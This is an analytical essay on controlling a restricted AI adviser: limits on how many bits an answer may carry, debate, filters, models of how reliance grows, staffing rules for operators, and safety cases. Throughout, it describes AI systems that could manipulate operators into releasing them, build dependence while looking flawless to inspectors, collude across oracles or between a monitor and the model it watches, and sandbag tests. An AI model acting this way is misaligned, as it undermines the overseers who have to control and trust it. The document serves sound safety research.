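It is easier to keep an answer both short and checkable when people decide for themselves what evidence to look at. An adviser that explains its answer chooses both the conclusion and the facts that support it. The company could choose the facts instead, by deciding beforehand on ten measurements and obtaining them itself for every treatment. The adviser would then supply only the three bits needed to pick one of the eight treatments, and the company could compare them all on the same evidence. If the adviser named a treatment that looked poor on all ten measurements, the company would have a good reason to investigate before spending money. However, the company would lose any insight that an explanation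 might have offered beyond those measurements.

Another possibility is *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Debate has done better than a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which debate or a similar method helped human judges more than a leading model that argued for the answer it thought right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can steer a judge even when the judge reaches the right verdict. An AI arguing truthfully that a bridge is unsafe could select evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected, which nobody had asked about. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can bias each statement too slightly for its opponent to challenge and still convey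 a great deal over a long debate. The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average bias over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single round, but the judge has to do more work, and the result applies only to this way of steering. Yudkowsky objects more fundamentally that sufficiently capable AIs could cooperate against the judge.

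### Filtering what the adviser writes

Operators could also have a weaker model rewrite every answer in its own words before readers see it. This would remove emotional language and many codes hidden in the adviser's wording, but a faithful rewrite would keep the conclusion and every supporting claim. Developers should not train the rewriting model on readers' reactions, because it might itself learn to persuade readers.

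Rewriting the operators' questions in neutral language, without the asker's name or tone, may be more valuable, because it gives an adviser much less information to use for flattery.

A filter that recognises manipulation is harder to build. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as manipulating people. A manipulator might consider many possible messages, predict the reader's response to each, and send the one that works best. An equally skilled defender would make the same predictions and could warn the reader. This is encouraging for people whose own AI is as capable as the attacker's. It helps the operators of a boxed adviser much less, because if they had an equally capable AI they could trust, they would ask it about the treatments instead.

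Even an equally skilled defender sees only the message the adviser sent, not the ones it rejected. The defender may notice that a message favours treatment 4 without knowing whether the evidence does too. Christiano expects the defender to notice after several messages that the errors keep pointing the same way, but a company may decide after the first message.

Operators could also begin with text, and allow images, sound and finally video only as they learn more about the system. Five seconds of speech contain about ten words, or 50 bits by the estimate used here, but a telephone-quality recording of them takes 320,000 bits. Most of those bits make no difference to a listener, but the recording also carries tone, accent and emotion, and leaves room for effects on people that nobody has discovered.

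A stricter filter would allow only proofs, computer code or scientific text. For proofs and code, software can enforce a formal grammar by blocking any symbol that couldn't continue a valid line. It can also delete comments and rename variables, since an adviser could use either to write messages to people. But a program is a complete design that takes effect as soon as someone runs it. No grammar can separate honest from misleading scientific text, since an article that leaves out the one animal study with bad results looks like any other article.

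### Whether a useful answer can be checked at all

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay concludes that none of these forms can help with what he thinks is most needed, a *pivotal act*, meaning an action large enough to save the world from other dangerous AIs. He writes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He argues that if people already knew how to perform such an act, they wouldn't need the AI. A useful answer must therefore depend on something they don't know, so they can't work out all its consequences. He also thinks the real world is too complicated for people to judge a plan by reading it.

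Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than producing one. He also rejected the idea that everything depends on a single act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly that other systems are unsafe, and people could check these one at a time.

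*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* questions the basis for this confidence about verification. People who study computation often have the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but they form it by thinking about NP, a class of problems defined as those whose correct solutions are easy to check. Choosing a treatment or a plan for the world's safety may not be that kind of problem.

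*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* responds to Yudkowsky by trying to turn important problems into checkable ones. It suggests that people might specify a molecular machine mathematically and extract the design from the adviser through interactive proofs, though it leaves open whether anyone could write the specification. The adviser couldn't choose a malicious design over an equally valid one, but people might still specify the wrong thing.

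Both sides have a point, because people can check for some things much more easily than for others. A trial can show whether treatment 4 helps patients to breathe, but it can't show that the treatment has no harmful effects, because there is no complete list of effects to look for. Christiano's examples from research and development also mostly involve people reviewing designs by colleagues who wanted the designs to work. Reviewers have much less experience with proposals from someone far more capable who wants to deceive them.

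Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against a limit on choice than against inspection. If the company's staff turn one of 1,024 outlines into a plan, they need good evidence that completing a random outline would almost never end in disaster, but they don't have to foresee every consequence of the plan. For ordinary drug development, they can draw on decades of experience. Nobody has a comparable record for actions large enough to decide the fate of the world, so *p* for those actions would be little more than a guess.

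## How influence grows when the adviser is consulted again and again

Limiting the information in each answer does not limit the total an adviser can send over repeated consultations. A drug company that asks one question a week, with 32 permitted answers (five bits) each time, receives 260 bits in a year, about as many as a 55-word reply carries. Later answers may also have more influence than earlier ones of the same size, because people will probably check the fifty-first answer less carefully after fifty good ones.

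### Answers that are safe only one at a time

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle picks from 32 harmless messages, but together they pick from 1,024 pairs that nobody has reviewed. If one pair would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half. A single oracle that answers twice would have the same opportunity if its reward were not episodic.

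Combinations can also do harm by accident. A company might confirm that each of its forty compounds is safe alone, ask the adviser which two to combine in one treatment, and get a pair that damages the liver. It would have to review all 780 possible pairs to rule this out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling each part before asking for the next. The operators check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down, and only then consult the second, so the first can gain nothing from what the second says. This requires the operators to be able to check half an answer. If a company numbers 1,024 compounds at random, the first half of the best compound's number means nothing by itself. If the company instead sorts them into 32 chemical families of 32, it can ask for a family, test a few members and reward the first oracle before asking the second for a compound. The company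 may then miss the best compound, because that compound may belong to a family whose other members are poor.

Under the earlier limit on risk, the worst of *N* answers is at most *N* times as risky as a random one. Suppose a random answer from a list of 32 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster. The worst answer then has at most a 0.0032% chance. If this remains true at every question, whatever the adviser has said before, a hundred questions carry a total risk of at most 0.32%. But if the danger comes from combinations of answers, the operators have to apply the limit to whole sequences. Four such 5-bit answers can form more than a million sequences, so the limit guarantees nothing, even if a random sequence also has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster.

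The milder figure of 0.32% also depends on people staying equally careful, since even a random answer becomes riskier if they stop checking.

### How reliance changes

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds this problem into a mathematical model. *Reliance*, written ε, is the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice without independent judgement. In each round, the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can raise reliance for the next round:

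ε(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) ε(*t*) + *h* (1 − ε(*t*))

Here *h* is how much a message builds dependence and *d* is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε(*t*) makes each increase smaller as reliance rises. With *h* = 0.01 and no fading, the first such message raises reliance from 0 to 1%, and the second raises it to 1.99%. With fading, an adviser that sends these messages every round brings reliance to *h*/(*h* + *d*), which is 50% if *h* and *d* are equal.

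Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and may never notice the loss.

To measure that loss, Oberman asks how good a result people can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone values a hard task but not an easy alternative, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. If their reliance is 47%, they can guarantee doing the hard task only 53% of the time. The guarantee is no higher if the adviser always recommends the hard task. The person then loses nothing in practice, but could not resist if the adviser changed its recommendation.

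### When building reliance pays

In Oberman's main example, the adviser is rewarded for the reader's approval, as in the approval training described earlier. It can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the reader. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question the same answer less and rate it more highly. The answer that builds reliance therefore earns less approval now but more in every later round.

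Suppose that a fully reliant reader rates any answer 1 point higher than an independent reader would, that a reliance-building answer loses 0.1 points, and that *h* is 0.01 with no fading. Suppose also that the adviser values a point in the next round at 0.95 points now. This figure is its *discount factor*, γ, and a higher γ means a more patient adviser.

The first reliance-building answer raises every later rating by 0.01 points. With γ = 0.95, all the later rounds together are worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …, or 19 rounds today, so the gain is 0.19 points for a cost of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, they are worth only 9 rounds, and the gain of 0.09 doesn't cover the cost. The adviser breaks even when the later rounds are worth exactly ten. In general, building reliance can pay only if γ is above

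γ* = *c* / (*a* · *h* + *c*(1 − *d*))

where *a* is the approval that full reliance adds and *c* is the cost of a reliance-building answer. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909.

Each further step benefits the adviser less, because there is less reliance left to gain. At a reliance of about 47%, the benefit has fallen from 0.19 points to 0.1 and no longer exceeds what the adviser gives up to get it. Reliance reaches this level after 64 rounds, and from then on the adviser always gives the most helpful answer. An inspector who arrived in round 65 would therefore see the adviser behave perfectly, even though the person now follows nearly half its advice without thinking.

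More patient advisers go further. With the same costs, the adviser stops at about 90% if γ is 0.99 and 99% if γ is 0.999. It does this only to gain approval, without any hostility or wish to escape. An adviser with a γ of 0.9 would never begin, even if it valued approval just as much, so testing what a system wants can miss the danger if the tests are much shorter than the relationship.

### What a short list of answers changes

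The adviser in this example has only three possible messages per round, or less than 1.6 bits: the helpful answer, the reliance-building one, and one that tells the person to do what they were already going to do. The result implies that having few possible messages does not by itself stop reliance from growing, though Oberman does not present it as a test of low-bandwidth advice.

On a real list, at least one permitted answer would probably build reliance on the adviser if the operators already have a favourite. For example, if a drug company's list of forty compounds includes the one its chief chemist prefers, naming that compound could flatter the chemist as much as a paragraph of praise.

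Still, a bare name probably builds reliance more slowly than a warm and fluent page. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly, and a name from a list comes with no justification. If *h* fell from 0.01 to 0.005 and nothing else changed, the first reliance-building answer would gain the adviser 0.095 points, less than it would lose in approval, so the adviser would never give one. But the adviser might also lose less approval when its answers are terse, and then a smaller gain would be enough to make a reliance-building answer worthwhile. Nobody has measured either effect.

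Limiting an adviser to a short list of recommendations may also help because a person's reliance on it can then work against it. Oberman proves that more reliance never weakens an adviser that can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. But if the adviser can say only "choose B" and would gain from the person choosing A, more reliance makes A less likely. Operators could rarely plan for this, since they would need to know the adviser's goals.

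### What each safeguard limits

Oberman compares three ways of controlling the growth of reliance.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check at launch | Reliance on the first day | Growth after that |
| Fixed cap on reliance | How much control people can lose through reliance at any time | The adviser's incentive to build reliance up to the cap |
| Regular reset | The incentive to build reliance, if sessions are short enough | How much influence the adviser can gain within a session |

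A check at launch might establish that people ignore the adviser and that no single message can change their behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. The second condition is true by definition, because people follow a message only as often as they rely on the adviser, so it would still hold at 90% reliance. Oberman proves that no check of the starting level of reliance can guarantee a useful limit on later losses unless it also accounts for how long people will keep consulting the adviser.

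A cap has to come from outside the conversation, so that nothing the adviser says can raise it. A company might, for example, decide a fixed share of its questions without consulting the adviser. The protection holds whatever the adviser wants, but it is weaker than it sounds over a long period. Oberman's general limit on the value that people can no longer guarantee is

loss ≤ cap / (1 − γ)²

If each round is worth at most 1 and γ is 0.95, the whole future is worth at most 20. A cap of 1% then limits the loss to 4, a fifth of that total, and a cap of 5% gives no assurance. These are worst cases, and in the example with the hard and easy tasks, the person would lose at most 5% of the value under a 5% cap.

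The worst cases involve steps that people can't reverse. Suppose the adviser recommends every week that a company sell the rights to its best compound. Even if the cap works as intended every week and the company follows only 5% of the recommendations, the chance that it still owns the rights is 36% after twenty weeks and less than 1% after a hundred.

Operators could also wipe the adviser's memory at regular intervals. In Oberman's model, this returns the person's reliance to its starting level, so the adviser can benefit from any reliance it builds only until the session ends. If reliance starts at zero, a reliance-building answer in the first round of a 15-round session loses the adviser 0.1 points and gains it 0.097. In a 16-round session the gain rises to 0.102, so the adviser gives such an answer.

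| Rounds between resets | Reliance-building answers per session | Reliance by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 4 | 4% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

Going slightly over the limit does little harm here, since a 16-round session ends with reliance at just 1%. Finding the limit is harder, because operators don't know how many points an adviser loses by giving a reliance-building answer. If it lost 0.05 points instead of 0.1, the longest session without any incentive to build reliance would be six rounds instead of fifteen. The calculation also covers only an adviser that wants approval. One with another goal might build reliance however many points it lost. In 15 rounds with *h* = 0.01, it could raise reliance from zero to 13%, or to 48% if people already followed 40% of its advice. If it could build rapport much faster, with *h*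 = 0.2, it could raise reliance from zero to 96% in a single session.

The more basic problem is that people get into the habit of relying on the adviser. Erasing its memory stops it from using what it has learned about them, but they still remember it and may still trust it. To produce the reset in the model, operators would have to take a long break or hand over to colleagues who had never used the adviser.

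Taking a break from AI can change people's habits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who took the longer break asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and spent more time socialising. They were also slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and still were two weeks after they resumed using AI. The results do not show whether people judged the AI's advice more independently when they returned.

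Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects the adviser has already had. If it persuaded a company to close a laboratory last year, the company will have fewer options this year, even if its staff now think independently. Oberman therefore recommends installing these safeguards at the start. However, a cap also limits good advice, and an adviser that is reset has to learn about each project again.

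### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. The model represents trust with a single number, although real trust varies from one subject to another, and the person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it. A chemist might instead read the name of a compound, wonder why the adviser chose it, and then think of a better one. Someone who can use advice this way can guarantee a result at least as good as the person in the model can, so the theory may exaggerate their loss.

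The model also lets reliance grow whether the advice is good or bad, and reliance falls only by fading over time. Real people react to mistakes, as the quiz participants did when they caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer, so a real adviser would lose some influence if it were caught.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats people's goals and skills as fixed, but an adviser might change what people want, and a driver who follows directions for years gets worse at navigating. A reset would not restore that skill. A cap also depends on the people who enforce it, and they may be using the same adviser.

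The exact stopping point of 47% applies only if reliance never fades. Oberman calculated four cases with fading, and in each the adviser had less influence than the stopping formula predicts. All the figures for cost, approval and growth are illustrative, since no experiment has estimated them for real users. The model shows that an adviser rewarded for approval can have a reason to build reliance, but it can't show how quickly reliance would grow in a particular company.

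### Reliance in real use

People may already rely on an AI adviser too much when it is checked at launch. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 participants difficult questions that they could decline to answer, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost stopped declining, whether they asked for its advice or simply saw it on the screen. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Operators who face heavy losses would probably become more careful too, but might not become careful enough.

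The evidence that reliance then grows is more mixed. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another version of Claude rated each conversation for signs that the user might be losing independent judgement. In its summary, Anthropic reports severe reliance or dependency in about 1 conversation in 2,500 and mild signs in about 1 in 150. In the severe cases, people consulted Claude dozens or hundreds of times on everything from legal matters to whether to shower or eat first.

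The researchers also looked for conversations in which people had evidently acted on Claude's words and regretted it, for example by sending a former partner a message Claude had written. They found about one in every 5,600 conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because many people who regret following advice never tell the adviser.

Users had generally asked for this kind of help and accepted it with little resistance, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily handing over their judgement while Claude obliged. This fits Oberman's model, in which a person can lose control without any single message overpowering them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to undermine the user's judgement, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A company asking technical questions may therefore face less risk than the headline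 rates suggest, although the ratings were much better at detecting distorted beliefs and values than at detecting an engineer's habit of accepting code unread.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. But the people giving ratings may have changed over that period, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study analysed each conversation separately and did not follow individuals, so it can't show that anyone's reliance grew.

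In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat a chatbot as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. This became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public collections. It also increased in 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 people. Many of the 52 had not realised how often they did this and were unhappy when they saw the analysis. Staff may therefore underestimate how much they depend on an adviser when their organisation asks them.

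Professional users also delegate more to AI as they gain experience. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, in which new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose with experience. However, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, especially when something looked unusual. They may have learned when checking was worthwhile, which is sensible if the agent is honest. A hostile adviser could exploit this habit by making its harmful answers look routine.

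These trends don't show that the adviser's style causes reliance to grow, because better AI and harder tasks could produce the same pattern. The experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer. It randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the flattering AI narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The change came mainly from people feeling understood, and greater certainty did not explain it. Flattery can evidently make people more inclined to return for advice. But the effect was small, appeared early and then persisted, whereas the model predicts a gradual rise.

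*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier five-week trial that found less cause for concern. People assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it and more satisfied, but reported no measurable increase in dependency. Five weeks may be too short to show an increase, and self-reports may be unreliable, since participants in *LLMs as Oracles* judged their own habits poorly. Still, dependency does not inevitably grow steadily just because people keep using an AI and like it.

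A company that counted only how often people consult an adviser would also miss how closely they follow its advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more in daily life were no more likely to ask for its help with a new task, but relied on it more once they had its advice. When participants could choose whether to ask, 53% of the responses closely matched the AI's text.

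Experts are susceptible too. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) discusses a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. The paper also notes that such studies measure whether people rely on AI appropriately but seldom test whether they can still reason well without it. For example, chemists who had followed an adviser's choices for two years might be making excellent decisions but have lost the ability to notice a bad one.

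To see whether reliance on a boxed adviser is growing, its operators would need to record what their own staff would decide without it, before anyone reads its answer. Checking answers one at a time will not reveal the trend. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time.

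## Using a restricted adviser in an organisation: procedures, costs and present practice

Limiting the adviser's answers works best if its users also follow rules about what to ask, who may ask and how to act on the reply. Researchers have proposed such rules since 2012. Nobody has tried most of them against a capable manipulator, and they all take time, which matters to a company whose rivals don't follow them.

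### Rules for asking questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended in 2012 that operators ask narrow questions, avoid long undirected conversations, and prefer answers that they can check and whose effects they can reverse. A question such as "Which of these forty compounds should have the next small trial?" lets the adviser influence one trial, while "What should we work on?" lets it influence the whole company. A long conversation gives the adviser time to gain the operators' trust and learn what persuades them. If checking fails to catch a wrong answer, a reversible decision limits the damage.

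Suppose the adviser recommends a compound that can't work and would cost £50 million to develop. If the company commits all the money at once, it loses all of it. If it pays in five instalments of £10 million, and a review before each later payment has a 50% chance of noticing the problem, it loses about £19 million on average. But if the reviewers have come to rely on the adviser and notice the problem only 10% of the time, the average loss rises to about £41 million.

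The company could also write its questions before each session, including follow-ups for each possible answer, so that the adviser's replies don't lead people into an undirected conversation.

### Who talks to the adviser

A more recent proposal borrows from security rules for staff in sensitive jobs. Only a small group would talk to a newly trained model, and they could not write code for the company's systems, change anyone's permissions or access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Even if the model persuaded one of them to release it, that person would be unable to do so.

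The group would work in pairs of people with very different backgrounds. One member of each pair would approve every answer before the other saw it, and the two would not talk directly. They would send less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. The company would choose people who are psychologically stable and have little personal information online, check on them every few months, and never move them into jobs that set its long-term direction. The model would keep no long-term memory of them.

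Working in pairs reduces the risk of manipulation only if both people must consent to a request and they aren't always persuaded by the same arguments. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of giving in to a particular request. If both must consent and they give in independently, the chance that the request is granted falls to 1%. If any argument that works on one would also work on the other, the chance stays at 10%, which is why people with different backgrounds are chosen. If either can grant the request alone, and they still give in independently, the chance rises to 19%.

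The time limit slows persuasion but doesn't prevent it. Even with the breaks, a pair could receive up to 60 messages in an eight-hour day. If each message had 294 words, the average for the unrestricted AI in Hackenburg's experiment, the pair would receive more than 17,000 words. The typical conversation in that experiment took 14 minutes and would take a little over 20 under this limit. If the operators also made the adviser choose each reply from a list of 32 answers, 60 replies would carry only 300 bits.

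The proposal assumes that someone the model has persuaded will be less effective than the model at persuading colleagues. That is plausible if the influence came from rapport or flattery, but less so if it came from a good argument for compound 4, which works just as well when a colleague repeats it. The company has to act on some of what the group reports, or it would have no reason to consult the adviser. Isolating the group therefore protects the company better against the adviser's release than against bad advice.

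| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | One answer changing many decisions | No direct test |
| No long undirected conversations | Growing trust and knowledge of the reader | Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message |
| Answers that people can check | Acting on a wrong answer | Most investors given bad advice still chose the worse fund, although two multiplications would have exposed it |
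| Reversible decisions | Lasting damage | No direct test |
| No other access for the group | Release by someone the model has persuaded | No direct test |
| Working in pairs | One person giving in | No direct test |
| Slow exchanges | Rapid persuasion | Limits on length and speed together cut the effect by about 30% |
| No memory of individuals | Arguments tailored to the reader | Personal details added less than half a point in tests on strangers |

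Developers could test the untried rules by training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the staff. However, the strong model might learn to exploit quirks of the weaker model that people don't share, which would make the test a poor measure of how well the rules protect people.

### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

A developer still has to decide whether its precautions are good enough. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, suggest that it make a *safety case*, a structured argument that using a particular system in a particular setting will not create an unacceptable risk. It starts with a main claim, which may include a number. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of a model copying its own weights out of the company is at most one in a million per year. The developer then divides this into narrower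 claims and supports each with evidence.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that one of those narrower claims should be that the model won't achieve the same result by manipulating employees. Existing precautions mostly check model-written code for sabotage. Persuasion is harder to spot because it can look like helpful advice. The developer can support the claim about manipulation in three ways.

An *inability* argument is a claim that the model couldn't manipulate the staff even if it tried. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a model does its best to manipulate people and fails. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet it, a developer would need about 4,600 attempts at each task with no successes. If each attempt needed a new participant, one task would require nearly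 half as many people as Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine of their experiments.

Even this result would fall far short of the main claim. If a model made 1,000 real attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once that year. The developer would need further reason to believe that attempts will be rare or that other safeguards will stop them.

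A developer can also argue indirectly that the model can't manipulate people because it lacks a skill it would need to do so, such as long-term planning or understanding what other people believe. This is weaker evidence, because the model may be able to manipulate people in a way that doesn't need that skill.

A model might also fail its tests on purpose. Testers can check for this by adding random noise to the model's weights. A model that lacks the skill being tested should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is hiding the skill may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the skill.

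In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought developers could still rely on inability arguments, since models were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation. That argument is harder to make now that Hackenburg's team has found that AI is more persuasive than professional canvassers. But changing a stranger's opinion on policy is very different from getting an employee to break security rules, and nobody has established how closely the two abilities are related.

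A *control* argument is that the company's safeguards would stop the model from manipulating people even if it tried to and was good at it. These safeguards include monitoring conversations, rewording answers, removing personal information from the model's memory, and training staff to recognise manipulation. Restricting the model to a short list of permitted answers would be an extreme safeguard of this kind.

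The developer tests its safeguards by having a separate team train a substitute model to manipulate people. Participants then work with the substitute on realistic tasks with the safeguards in place, and the developer measures how often manipulation succeeds. The result supports a safety case only if the real setting is no more dangerous than the test and the participants are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. The substitute must also be at least as good at manipulation as the real model, and the developer should leave a margin for differences it hasn't foreseen.

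Limiting who may use the adviser makes the condition about susceptibility easier to meet, because the developer has to consider five operators instead of thousands of employees. The developer could test the operators themselves, although people who know they are being tested may be more suspicious than usual.

The condition about the substitute's skill is the hardest to meet. Once a model is better at manipulation than human experts, the testing team can't be confident that its substitute is as good as the model. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore expect control arguments to fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

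A short list of answers could help in rehearsals. If the adviser has only 32 permitted answers, the testers can try every one and see what the operators do next. They don't have to be as clever as the adviser to find the answer that leads to the worst decision. With free text, they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. But a rehearsal can't reveal delayed harms or cover long sequences of answers. A year of weekly questions with 32 possible answers each allows about 10^78 sequences.

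In a *trustworthiness* argument, developers claim that the model could manipulate people but won't. They can look for evidence by creating realistic situations in which the model would gain from manipulating someone, or by examining records of its training. Dassanayake and colleagues consider both insufficient for highly capable models, which may recognise a test or learn to hide bad behaviour during training. They expect developers to depend on this kind of argument once the other two have failed, so developers would be relying on the least developed kind of evidence for the most capable systems.

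Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model that is similar to a safety case. The company assessed how much reassurance it had about each of the possible pathways to catastrophic harm it considered. It found strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to act reliably and undetected over a long period, and less about harms that could result from a single action. An adviser that makes one bad recommendation at a critical moment would be closer to the second case.

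### What the restrictions cost

A list works well when people already know the options. But a company that wants to know why a trial failed may need an explanation that nobody on its staff has thought of, and an engineer who asks for a program needs the code. People often realise what they should have asked only after seeing the first answer. Operators can give a restricted adviser as much background as they like, since the limit applies only to its replies, but more background also tells the adviser more about them.

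Asking for a long answer in pieces would be slow and would give up the protection of a short answer. At 60 five-bit answers a day, the company would need 333 working days to receive the 50-page drug design discussed earlier, and the pieces together would carry as much information as the whole design.

Writing the lists takes work too. If staff spend an hour investigating each of 32 options, one question takes four working days. They might have done some of that work anyway, but an unrestricted adviser could suggest the options in a minute.

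The resulting difference in speed could be large. Suppose a research programme would take 8 years without AI, and that an unrestricted adviser would double the pace while a restricted one would raise it by a quarter. A company with the unrestricted adviser would finish in 4 years, and a rival with the restricted one in 6.4. If the faster company gets the patent, the rival may earn nothing from its research.

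Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on who bears the losses. Suppose it costs a company £100 million in expected profit, and a disaster caused by manipulation would cost the company £2 billion. The company gains from the restriction only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. If the same disaster would cost society £200 billion, society gains once the reduction exceeds 0.05 points. If the reduction is between 0.05 and 5 points, a company that considers only its own losses will refuse a restriction that would benefit society.

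Google acknowledges part of this problem in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework warns that Google's safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allows Google to consider what competitors have released when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company does the same, one company's weak safeguards can justify weaker safeguards at all the others.

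A company could give up less usefulness by restricting only some uses. A weaker model that it understands better could write explanations and code, while the most capable model chose among options for a few important decisions. The weaker model would do everyday work less well, and the difference might be small for a summary and large for new research. The company would also have to keep the stronger model from influencing the weaker one, for instance by not training the weaker model on data the stronger one supplied.

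### How developers use their strongest models

Current practice is far from the restricted adviser. In late 2026, leading developers use their strongest models as agents that write code and help with research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated, although people remain involved. It finds no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

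Developers may restrict a powerful model by limiting who can use it. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that, for now, it would give only selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the model or come under its influence, but those with access can still receive long answers. The debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over keeping models internal is also about who should use them.

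Google's framework gives examples of safeguards for models that might act against their developers' wishes, including monitoring, auditing, further training and limiting what the model can do. Limiting the length or form of the model's advice could come under the last of these, but Google does not mention it.

Programmers routinely make language models choose from a fixed set of labels, for example to sort customers' emails, so the obstacle isn't mainly technical. They do this for convenience, and usually with models they have no particular reason to fear. An AI that monitors another AI can be closer to a restricted adviser. If it reports only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", it is in effect a one-bit adviser to the security team. Its answers are easy to process, but if it is colluding with the model it monitors, a false "not suspicious" could let a serious attack through. Dassanayake and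 colleagues therefore warn that developers have to account for possible collusion between the two.

### How companies and regulators treat manipulation

Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had also developed new tests with human participants. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and was still the current version five months later.

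The framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale by doing so. Google calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for such a model to protect its weights from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

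This level covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. If Google's framework covers a boxed adviser that steers its own operators, it does so under misalignment instead. A lower threshold there applies to models that are aware enough of their situation, and good enough at avoiding oversight, that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

If a model has reached the manipulation level, Google requires safeguards and a safety case before releasing it to outsiders, but does not require those safeguards for internal use. The model could therefore advise Google's own staff without them, unless it had also reached a threshold for misalignment or for automating AI research. In that case Google would also assess high-risk internal uses, and might monitor the model's written reasoning.

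Google also recommends less strict security for manipulation than for some other dangers, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and opponents can expose, but when only a few operators read an adviser's confidential answers, the public can't correct the operators if they are misled.

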